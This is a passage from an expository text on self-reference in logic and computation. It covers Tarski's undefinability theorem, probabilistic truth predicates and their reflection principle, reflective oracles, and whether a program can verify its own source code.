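All these examples look like tricks, and Grabmayr and colleagues try to define why. They call a construction uniform if it builds its sentence from every formula by the same basic operations, such as substituting and naming. Gödel's construction is uniform, and Kreisel's is not. But with a contrived coding, a uniform construction can still give a refutable Henkin sentence. They therefore also rule out codings that allow an expression to contain its own name, or an endless chain of expressions, each containing the name of the next. Together the two requirements exclude Kreisel's kind of example. The three logicians do not regard the requirements as final, because they also found a refutable Henkin sentence that meets both.

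None of this affects the incompleteness theorems, whose proofs use only the equivalence and work for every fixed point of standard provability. For other properties, the answer can depend on the choices. For example, the sentence stating that its own code number is even is true under one coding and false under another. Halbach expects stable answers for provability, but suggests that we should perhaps remain sceptical about whether arithmetic can fully represent self-reference.

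## Tarski's undefinability theorem and probabilistic truth predicates

The Gödel sentence is not a paradox, because a sentence can be true without having a proof. If arithmetic had a formula that defined truth for its own sentences, the same construction would produce a sentence equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction. In the early 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula, although it does have formulas that describe its own sentences and proofs.

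### The liar sentence in arithmetic

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds for the ordinary whole numbers. Suppose that some formula $\mathrm{Tr}(x)$ holds of exactly the Gödel numbers of true sentences. Then for every sentence $\varphi$, the equivalence

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$$

is true. Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula $\neg\mathrm{Tr}(x)$. This gives a sentence $\lambda$ for which PA proves

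$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner).$$

The theorems of PA are true, so this equivalence is true. But the first equivalence makes $\lambda$ equivalent to $\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$ when $\varphi$ is $\lambda$. So $\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$ would be true exactly when it is false, and therefore no such formula $\mathrm{Tr}$ exists.

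The function that swaps "true" and "false" has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem some function has no name. Here a name is a formula, and no formula holds of $a$ exactly when formula number $a$ is false of its own number.

The same two equivalences also show that no consistent theory $T$ can prove $\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, whichever formula is used as $\mathrm{Tr}$. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the theorem for every model of PA, meaning every structure in which the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one such model. Nonstandard models contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these.

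Tarski added the theorem to his long study of truth after he had sent the manuscript to the printer. The study was published in Polish in 1933. Gödel had found the theorem independently while working on his incompleteness theorems, and he described it in a 1931 letter to von Neumann but never published it.

### Why provability has a formula

The formula $\mathrm{Prov}(x)$ can define provability in $T$ because a program can check any proposed proof. Truth has no comparable check. For example, "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is true only if infinitely many cases hold, and checking finitely many of them cannot show that it is true. A proof would, but some true sentences have no proof in $T$.

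Provability also lacks properties that a truth predicate needs. For the Gödel sentence, $G \rightarrow \Box G$ is false. The scheme $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, which *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls the reflection principle for $T$, is true if the theorems of $T$ are true, but by Löb's theorem a consistent $T$ cannot prove every instance of it.

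Tarski's theorem gives a quick proof that arithmetic is incomplete. An arithmetic formula defines provability in $T$, but none defines truth, so the provable sentences are not the same as the true ones. If all theorems of $T$ are true, some truth must therefore be unprovable. Unlike Gödel's proof, this one doesn't produce an example of an unprovable truth, and it assumes that the theorems of $T$ are true, which is stronger than assuming that $T$ is consistent.

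Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its sentences. A program can compute whether a sentence that needs no search, such as $2 + 3 = 5$, is true. For sentences of the form "there is a number that passes this computable test", truth is defined by a formula stating that some number passes. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" needs a more complicated formula, but one exists for any fixed number of alternations. *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) notes that one can define partial truth predicates for the ordinary numbers, but not a truth predicate for all formulas.

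These partial formulas are consistent because their liar sentences fall just outside their range. Let $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ define truth for sentences with at most $n$ alternations, and let $\lambda_n$ be equivalent to $\neg\mathrm{Tr}_n(\ulcorner \lambda_n \urcorner)$. Since $\lambda_n$ has more than $n$ alternations, $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ is false of it, and so $\lambda_n$ is true.

### Levels and gaps

Tarski's own solution was to use a series of languages. $L_0$ is arithmetic, $L_1$ adds a predicate $\mathrm{Tr}_0$ for truth in $L_0$, $L_2$ adds a predicate for truth in $L_1$, and so on. The sentence "this sentence is not true in $L_0$" belongs to $L_1$ but not to $L_0$, so its claim is correct. However, no language in the series can express that all of its own theorems are true. People who talk about each other's statements may also be unable to choose a level. In an example the philosopher Saul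 Kripke gave in 1975, Dean asserts that everything Nixon said about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean said about Watergate is false. Each statement would need a higher level than the other.

Kripke kept a single truth predicate and allowed it to be undefined for some sentences. The construction starts with the predicate undefined everywhere. The sentence $0 = 0$ is true without using the predicate, so the first stage makes "$0 = 0$ is true" true, the next stage does the same for the claim that this new sentence is true, and so on through infinitely many stages until nothing new appears. The result is a least fixed point, as in Kleene's first recursion theorem, at which $\varphi$ and "$\varphi$ is true" always have the same status. The liar sentence never gets a value. Neither does the sentence "this sentence is true", although other fixed points make it true or false.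 The liar sentence is not true, but the language cannot express this, because a sentence that states it is equivalent to the liar sentence and so has no value either. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that no predicate in such a language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many properties of interest, not just odd examples, become undefined once self-reference is involved.

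### Probabilities in place of truth values

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wanted to know whether an idealised reasoner could have accurate opinions about its own opinions. At a MIRI workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano proposed giving sentences probabilities instead of truth values. He and his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent the next week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that worked. They published a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, in 2013.

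Let $\mathbb{P}$ be a function that gives each sentence a number. It is coherent if there is a probability distribution over models such that $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is the probability that $\varphi$ holds in a model drawn at random. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that a few simple conditions are enough for this:

- $\mathbb{P}(\varphi) = \mathbb{P}(\varphi \wedge \psi) + \mathbb{P}(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)$,
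- tautologies have probability 1,
- contradictions have probability 0.

(Readers of the walkthrough noticed a gap. The conditions do not obviously make $\varphi \wedge \psi$ and $\psi \wedge \varphi$ equally probable, so one should also require that equivalent sentences have equal probability.)

These conditions suffice because we can use them to build a theory at random, going through all sentences in order. Whenever the theory so far neither proves nor refutes a sentence, we add either the sentence, with its conditional probability given the theory so far, or its negation. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model. The probability that it contains $\varphi$ is $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$.

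Next, we add to the language a symbol $P$ meant to stand for $\mathbb{P}$. Now $P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < 1$ is a sentence, and $\mathbb{P}$ assigns it a probability. Nothing yet connects the symbol with the function, so a coherent $\mathbb{P}$ could assign probability 1 to both $\varphi$ and the sentence $P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) = 0$.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The obvious requirement is that $\mathbb{P}$ should be exactly right about its own values. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

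$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \iff \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

No coherent $\mathbb{P}$ meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $G$ for which $T$ proves

$$G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1.$$

(In this section, $G$ is this sentence and no longer Gödel's.)

If $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$, the left-to-right direction gives probability 1 to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$. That sentence is equivalent to $G$, so $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, a contradiction. If $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, then $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$ also has probability 1, and the right-to-left direction gives $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$, again a contradiction.

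Much less than full accuracy can cause trouble if the theory itself has to prove it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal set of axioms for probability, with the rule that anything provable has probability 1. It then adds one principle of introspection, which is that if $\varphi$ has probability 1, then so does the sentence "$\varphi$ has probability 1". The result is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to "$\lambda$ does not have probability 1", and reasons inside the theory:

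1. If $\lambda$ has probability 1, then by introspection "$\lambda$ has probability 1" has probability 1 too.
2. That sentence is equivalent to $\neg\lambda$, so $\neg\lambda$ has probability 1.
3. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so $\lambda$ does not have probability 1.
4. This is what $\lambda$ claims, so the theory has proved $\lambda$, and by the rule $\lambda$ has probability 1.

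The introspection principle resembles condition L3 for provability, $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$, which is harmless. The two cases differ at step 3. A theory of arithmetic cannot prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, whereas the corresponding fact about probabilities follows from the axioms.

### Reflection with open intervals

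Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction of the exact requirement. For every sentence $\varphi$ of the extended language and all rational $a$ and $b$,

$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \implies \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

This is their reflection principle. If $\mathbb{P}(\varphi) = 0.7$, for example, then $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to the claim that $P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner)$ is between 0.69999 and 0.70001, and the same holds for every narrower interval around 0.7. It need not give probability 1 to the claim that the value is exactly 0.7.

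The reflection principle also implies a weaker form of its converse. If $\mathbb{P}$ assigns positive probability to $a \le P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \le b$, then $a \le \mathbb{P}(\varphi) \le b$. If $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ were above $b$, the principle would give probability 1 to $P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) > b$, a contradiction. The case below $a$ is similar.

The sentence $G$ is no longer contradictory. As before, $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$ implies $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, so $\mathbb{P}(G)$ must be 1. This has two consequences.

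- $G$ is equivalent to $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$, so that sentence has probability 1 as well.
- For every rational $a < 1$, we have $a < \mathbb{P}(G) < 2$, so by the reflection principle $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) > a$ has probability 1.

So $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to the claim that the probability of $G$ is below 1, and also to the claims that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Any finite set of these claims is consistent, but for all of them to hold, the models underlying $\mathbb{P}$ must be nonstandard. In these models, $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

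In fact $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is exactly 1, so if $P$ stands for $\mathbb{P}$, then $G$ is false. $\mathbb{P}$ therefore gives probability 1 to a false sentence. In a theory such as standard set theory, which proves that every positive real number is larger than $1/n$ for some $n$, the sentences with probability 1 are also ω-inconsistent. They include the claim that the gap between $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ and 1 is larger than $1/n$ for some $n$, but also, for each particular $n$, the claim that it is not. The draft accepts these consequences, and its closing lines claim that one can overcome the liar paradox "by tolerating an infinitesimal error".

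For a less extreme case, let $G_{0.3}$ be a sentence equivalent to $P(\ulcorner G_{0.3} \urcorner) < 0.3$. If its probability were below 0.3, the reflection principle would force it to be 1, and if it were above 0.3, the principle would force it to be 0. So $\mathbb{P}(G_{0.3}) = 0.3$. $\mathbb{P}$ therefore gives probability 0.3 to the claim that $G_{0.3}$ has probability below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to the claim that it has probability 0.3 or more. By the same argument, a sentence with threshold 0.5 must have probability 0.5, so $\mathbb{P}$ cannot give every sentence probability 0 or 1.

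### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof has to show that some function $\mathbb{P}$ satisfies its own reflection principle. For any coherent $\mathbb{P}$ that gives the theorems of $T$ probability 1, the principle requires that the sentence $a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b$ have probability 1 for every $\varphi$ and all rational $a, b$ with $a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b$. Let $f(\mathbb{P})$ be the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to these sentences and to the theorems of $T$. If $\mathbb{P} \in f(\mathbb{P})$, then $\mathbb{P}$ satisfies the reflection principle.

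The sentence $G_{0.3}$ shows how this works for a single value. Suppose we propose the probability $q$ for it.

| Proposed value $q$ | What the demanded sentences settle | Probabilities that $G_{0.3}$ can then have |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | the value of $P$ is below 0.3, so $G_{0.3}$ holds | only 1 |
| above 0.3 | the value of $P$ is above 0.3, so $G_{0.3}$ fails | only 0 |
| exactly 0.3 | the value of $P$ is extremely close to 0.3, on either side | anything from 0 to 1 |

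Only $q = 0.3$ is among the probabilities in its own row. If the required sentences had to determine the value exactly, the last row would contain only 0, and no $q$ would meet this condition.

The proof handles all sentences at once by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For a function that assigns a set of points to each point of a space, the theorem gives conditions under which some point belongs to the set assigned to it. The version needed here requires the space to be convex and compact. The coherent functions form such a space, since any average of two of them is coherent and every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a coherent function.

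The sets $f(\mathbb{P})$ must also be convex and non-empty. Convexity follows in the same way. To find a member of $f(\mathbb{P})$, take any model of $T$ and let the symbol $P$ denote $\mathbb{P}$. The required sentences all hold in this model, so the coherent function that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in it belongs to $f(\mathbb{P})$.

The last condition is that if functions $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$ converge to $\mathbb{P}$, and members $\mathbb{P}'_n$ of the sets $f(\mathbb{P}_n)$ converge to $\mathbb{P}'$, then $\mathbb{P}'$ belongs to $f(\mathbb{P})$. The intervals are open so that this condition holds. If $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is strictly between $a$ and $b$, then so is $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for all large $n$. For those $n$, $\mathbb{P}'_n$ assigns probability 1 to $a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b$, and so does the limit $\mathbb{P}'$. The argument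 fails with exact values, because numbers can approach 0.3 without ever equaling it.

### What the principle cannot do

The proof is nonconstructive. It shows that a suitable $\mathbb{P}$ exists but gives no method for computing its values, and no program can even approximate them to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, the random construction of a theory from $\mathbb{P}$ could be made deterministic by always adding a sentence or negation whose conditional probability is clearly above zero. The result would be a consistent theory that contains $T$, settles every sentence and has axioms that a program can recognise, which Rosser's theorem rules out.

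One early reader objected that the draft did not show $\mathbb{P}$ to be definable in the language, so a metalanguage might have slipped in unnoticed. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, adapts the Kakutani argument to a limit-computable distribution, for which a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Arithmetic can define such a function, so a form of the liar returns. Take an arithmetical sentence $H$ equivalent to "$\mathbb{P}(H) < 1$", with the definition of $\mathbb{P}$ written out in place of the symbol $P$. If $\mathbb{P}(H) < 1$, then $H$ is true, and if $\mathbb{P}(H) = 1$, then $H$ is false. So $\mathbb{P}$ assigns either a probability below 1 to a truth or probability 1 to a falsehood. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses Tarski's theorem to prove more generally that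 arithmetic cannot define any probability function, in the framework of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, that assigns 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one.

**The system cannot give its own reflection principle probability 1.** The principle holds of $\mathbb{P}$ for each sentence and interval separately. Let $R$ be the single sentence which states that $P$ is coherent, gives the theorems of $T$ probability 1 and satisfies the principle for all sentences and intervals at once. The argument that $G$ must have probability 1 uses only what $R$ states, so $T$ proves that $R$ implies $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) = 1$. This contradicts $G$, so $T$ also proves that $R$ implies $\neg G$. If $\mathbb{P}(R)$ were 1, $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would therefore be 0. But the principle gave $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, so $\mathbb{P}(R) < 1$.

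*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that if $\mathbb{P}$ satisfies the reflection principle, it cannot give $R$ positive probability. The argument is similar, with $G$ replaced by a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability, given $R$, is below 1. This result ended a plan to build up trust gradually by starting with a small probability for $R$ and repeatedly updating on it. According to the post, a coherent function can give probability 1 to an inner principle like $R$ if it does not have to satisfy the outer one, but nobody had written up the proof. The post leaves open whether some weaker inner principle would work.

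**Infinite sequences.** Imagine an infinite row of agents, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a button that at least one of them should press. Each agent would rather leave it to a later one. Agent $n$ therefore presses the button only if

$$P(\text{some agent after } n \text{ presses}) < 1 - 2^{-n}.$$

Let $B_n$ be the claim that some agent after agent $n$ presses the button, and suppose for contradiction that $\mathbb{P}(B_n) < 1 - 2^{-n}$. Since $B_{n+1}$ implies $B_n$, $\mathbb{P}(B_{n+1})$ is no higher, so it is below agent $n+1$'s threshold. By the reflection principle, agent $n+1$ then presses with probability 1, which makes $\mathbb{P}(B_n) = 1$ and contradicts the assumption. So $\mathbb{P}(B_n) \geq 1 - 2^{-n}$ for every $n$. Since $\mathbb{P}(B_n) \geq \mathbb{P}(B_m) \geq 1 - 2^{-m}$ for every $m > n$, $\mathbb{P}(B_n)$ must be 1. But then every agent's threshold is met, so by the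 reflection principle $\mathbb{P}$ assigns probability 0 to each particular agent pressing, even though it assigns probability 1 to some agent pressing.

Ordinary logic has the same problem. In a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. In the button example, the agent who finally presses the button has a nonstandard number, so that agent is not in the row. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

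Other logicians have tried to keep exact statements about probability. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* extends Kripke's construction to sentences about probability. Some of these sentences then have only a range of probabilities, which for a badly behaved sentence may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers no ordinary program can compute. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether an ordinary program stops. It cannot in general determine whether programs that use the halting oracle stop, because the usual self-defeating program can be written with the oracle too. A stronger oracle can, but it fails in the same way for programs that use it, and so on, which gives a hierarchy much like Tarski's.

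Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, designed an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. The machines can flip coins, so their outputs have probabilities. A question consists of a machine $M$ and a rational number $p$, and asks, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Take first the machines that are certain to stop with output 0 or 1. An oracle $O$ is reflective if

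- it always answers 1 when $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$,
- it always answers 0 when $M$ outputs 1 with probability less than $p$.

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Its answers are independent, even when a machine repeats a question. As Jan Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the randomness in a machine's output then comes from both its own coin flips and the oracle's answers.

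The analogue of the liar sentence is a machine $M$ that gets its own code by the recursion theorem, queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the result. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$.

- If $1 - x$ is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. Then $x = 1$ and $M$ never outputs 1, a contradiction.
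- If $1 - x$ is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. Then $x = 0$ and $M$ always outputs 1, a contradiction.
- If $1 - x$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and it satisfies the definition by answering 1 half the time.

So the oracle has to randomise. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this question with probability 1/2. If the machine uses a threshold $p$ instead, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, which matches the sentences with thresholds in the probabilistic logic.

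A machine can use the oracle to find the probability of any other machine's output to any chosen accuracy, without running that machine. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Near a boundary the answers may be random, but the estimates still converge on the right value. The machine cannot get a reliable answer to whether a probability is exactly 1/2. If it could, a machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, then make either answer wrong by outputting 1 if the answer was yes and flipping a fair coin if it was no.

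The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, this time in an infinite-dimensional version. It considers all ways of assigning each machine $M$ a probability $e(M)$ of outputting 1 and each question an answer probability. The value of $e(M)$ must agree with the machine's next step. If $M$ flips a fair coin and continues as $N$ or $N'$, then $e(M)$ must be the average of $e(N)$ and $e(N')$. If $M$ consults the oracle, $e(M)$ is a similar average, weighted by the answer probability. The answer probability for $(M, p)$ must be 1 if $e(M)$ is above $p$ and 0 if it is below, and can be anything if the two are equal. As in the table for $G_{0.3}$, the freedom in the last case allows a fixed point.

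Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to get the oracle from a Nash equilibrium of a suitable game when the set of questions is finite and includes every query its machines can make, and each machine can make only a limited number of queries. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Standard methods for finding equilibria then give the oracle's answer probabilities.

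### Machines that never stop

The definition extends to machines that may run forever. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.4. A reflective oracle must then treat $M$ as if it output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.4 between the two outputs, and the definition does not specify how. For a machine that always runs forever, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, because its answers about such a machine could also describe a machine that halts.

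A reflective oracle's freedom in answering queries about machines that never halt brings back the procrastination paradox. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent uses the oracle to decide whether to press a button or leave it to a later agent. The machine it queries checks the later agents in order and outputs 1 when it finds one that presses. If none does, the machine runs forever, so the oracle may treat it as if it were certain to output 1. Each agent then gets the answer that a later agent will press the button, so none of them presses it.

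### How hard a reflective oracle is to compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within 1/4, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any given question. Then a deterministic program could obtain its own code, estimate this probability for the question "does this program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?", and output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because the program always gives the same output, the oracle must answer the question correctly with certainty. The estimate is then within 1/4 of 0 or 1, so the program outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which makes that answer wrong.

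The original existence proof left open whether any formula of arithmetic could define a reflective oracle. In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a program can keep guessing "runs forever" until it sees the program in question stop.

Their definition was looser than the original. It let the oracle randomise at every threshold $p$ in the range that a machine's missing probability leaves open, such as everything from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, and it covered only machines with two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, proved the result for any finite set of outputs and for the stricter definition, which lets the oracle randomise at only one value for each machine. They used it to solve a game theory problem from 1993, which was to find a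 large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect their opponents to use strategies from that class.

### A predictor in its own class

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits. It mixes the predictions of all hypotheses that programs can express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The mixture predicts almost as well as any of these hypotheses, but programs can compute its predictions only in the limit. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle does not solve this problem, because their best predictor then needs a stronger oracle. Giving them the stronger oracle raises the same problem again.

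With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is a member of the class it predicts. Let $\xi(\sigma)$ be the probability that this predictor gives to a string of bits $\sigma$. For every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class,

$$\xi(\sigma) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(\sigma),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$. Since machines with the oracle can compute $\xi$'s predictions, a hypothesis can also use those predictions as a component and remain in the class.

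Kusum uses this to study patterns that cover only part of the data. In one such pattern, every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, while the bits in odd positions follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, but a version that rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 learns it. The reflective predictor $\xi$ can be compared with a hypothesis $\nu$ that copies $\xi$'s predictions at the odd positions and gives probability 1 to a repetition at the even ones. The two agree at the odd positions, so those factors cancel in $\nu(\sigma)/\xi(\sigma)$. The ratio is therefore the product of $1/\xi(\text{correct bit})$ over the even positions, and by the inequality it never exceeds $2^{K(\nu)}$.

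Each even position at which $\xi$ gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at least doubles this product. If the description of $\nu$ takes 100 bits, this can happen at most 100 times in the infinite sequence, no matter how the odd bits are generated. Kusum extends the argument to models that give only upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit, and shows that $\xi$'s predictions almost surely approach the permitted range. She also constructs a best predictor whose predictions can be used to compute every hypothesis in the class.

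## What a program's own code tells it and what it leaves out

Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do. Discussions of the theory often assume that the agent has its own source code through a quine. In one online discussion, a participant asked how such an agent could verify that the code is its own. Suppose the agent stores a text S that is meant to be its code. Can a programmer build the agent to answer "yes" if S is its code, but "no" if somebody has replaced S with another text S′ and left the rest of the agent unchanged? The answer depends on how the agent gets the text.

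### Given, read and computed code

A program can receive its code as input, for example when a user types it in. The input could be any text, so receiving it doesn't prove that it is the program's code. The self-recognising program $E$ from the section on the recursion theorem can check, because it rebuilds its own text and detects any input that differs from it.

A program can also read its code from a file or from memory, as with `open(__file__).read()` in Python or the constant `*` that Jones and his colleagues added to a small language. The result is only as reliable as the operating system or interpreter that does the reading. A rootkit, malicious software hidden in the operating system, could return the original file while the computer runs an altered one.

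Finally, a program can compute its code by the construction in the recursion theorem. This needs no outside help, but it relies on data stored in the program. Suppose someone takes the program that prints its own length, changes `len(t)` to `len(s)` inside the string and leaves the other two lines alone:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(s))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The program now computes a text that ends in `print(len(s))`, but it still runs `print(len(t))`. The output is still 63, so nothing in the run shows the error.

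This does not contradict the recursion theorem. The construction did not produce the altered program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the text this program computes is its own.

### Checking the stored text

The participants in the discussion concluded that the agent cannot notice the replacement unless an outside device reads its code back to it. This is right for the program above, but a program that stores its code twice can notice:

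```
d = "s = 's = %r\\nt = s %% s\\nprint(d == t)'\nt = s % s\nprint(d == t)"
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(d == t)'
t = s % s
print(d == t)
```

Here `d` corresponds to S. It holds the text of the last three lines, and putting `d =` and a quotation of `d` in front of that text gives the whole program. The last three lines also compute their own text, store it in `t`, and compare it with `d`. The program prints `True`. Changing only the string in `d` makes it print `False`, because `t` does not depend on `d`.

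But now nothing checks `s`. If someone changes `d == t` to `t == d` throughout both strings, the two stored texts agree again and the program prints `True`, although its last line is still `print(d == t)`. Replacing the last line with `print(True)` is even easier. A third copy would have the same weakness, because a change can affect any check inside the program. To catch every change, the agent's designer needs a check that changes to the agent cannot affect, such as a second computer that reads the agent's memory and compares it with the original text.

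If someone replaces a program's data and instructions consistently, the new program correctly computes its own code, but it isn't the program the designer built. It can't detect the replacement by computing its code, because the code contains no record of what the designer intended, unless the designer included one and nobody has altered it.

### Code and running state

A program's code normally stays the same during a run, but its state changes at every step. The state consists of the values of the variables, the contents of memory and the position in the instructions. When $E$ runs on two different inputs, its code is the same both times but its states differ.

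Some questions about a program can't be answered from its code alone. If a neural network misclassifies an image, the code that defines the artificial neurons and the learning rule usually doesn't explain why. One also has to examine the numbers that training produced, which are in the computer's memory.

A program can usually read any of its variables, but it cannot keep a complete literal copy of its memory in one part of that memory, for the same reason that a finite text cannot contain a full quotation of itself. The program could write the copy to an external disk, but its state changes while it writes, so the finished copy shows an earlier state.

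An exact description of a program's state can be much shorter than a copy of it. If a program takes no input, its code and a number $k$ determine its state after $k$ steps, so with enough spare memory it can obtain its code and recompute any of its earlier states. A program that takes input also needs a record of the input it has received. In special cases, a program can describe a complete future state. For example, a program that is about to erase its memory and stop can first print that its memory will contain only zeros.

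The code also leaves out the hardware. The same program can run on a laptop, on a server or with pencil and paper. A programmer could add a description of the computer to the code, including which voltages stand for 0 and 1, and the program could compute that description along with the rest of its text. But the recursion theorem guarantees only that the text is the program's own, so someone would have to examine the computer to check that the description is accurate.

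A program's code also leaves out its surroundings. If two computers run the same program and have received the same input, their code and state are identical, so neither program can determine which computer it is running on.

### "An agent can't fit inside its own head"

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it acts on would have to model itself in every detail to model that world in every detail, so its self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. They conclude that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Some readers of such arguments have objected that a quine shows the opposite.

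The argument about size shows that no agent can hold, as one part of itself, a complete and detailed copy of its present state. The quine shows that an agent can compute the exact text of its program, which can be tiny compared with the state. For example, the 16-character Python program `x = bytes(10**9)` fills a billion bytes of memory.

Demski and Garrabrant use quines in an example where an agent and its universe are two programs that refer to each other's source code. They also allow that an agent smaller than the world might have the correct model of it, in the sense that it knows the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Code is related to state in a similar way. The limit applies to a model with every detail worked out, not to a short description that determines those details.

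An agent that has its own code still needs to connect that code with something in the world. The recursion theorem supplies the code's text but not this link. Demski and Garrabrant describe one approach, in which the agent keeps what it finds by introspection separate from its hypotheses about the universe and links the two with a "bridging hypothesis", such as "the computer in this room is running the program with this text". They are not sure that this three-part structure is right.

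### Machines as lists of what they know

A program that has its own code may still output falsehoods, and having the code does not in general reveal whether it does. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied a precise version of this problem, asking whether a machine can know that it is a machine and whether it can know which machine it is.

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2018) imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows, then keeping only the sentences in the language of arithmetic extended by a symbol $K$. The sentence $K\varphi$ means that the machine knows $\varphi$, which here means only that $\varphi$ is on the list. Since a program produces the list, the list is $W_e$ for some $e$, where $W_e$ is the set of (Gödel numbers of) sentences that program $e$ lists.

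Such a machine need not be intelligent. One that lists nothing never makes a mistake, while one that lists every sentence includes the false sentence $0 \neq 0$. A machine that lists exactly the theorems of PA lists only true sentences, but for some $\varphi$ it does not list "if I know $\varphi$, then $\varphi$".

To exclude trivial cases, Alexander requires the following.

| Requirement | Formula |
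|---|---|
| The machine knows logic | $K\varphi$ for every tautology $\varphi$ |
| It knows what follows from what it knows | $K(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (K\varphi \rightarrow K\psi)$ |
| It knows arithmetic | $K\varphi$ for every axiom $\varphi$ of PA |
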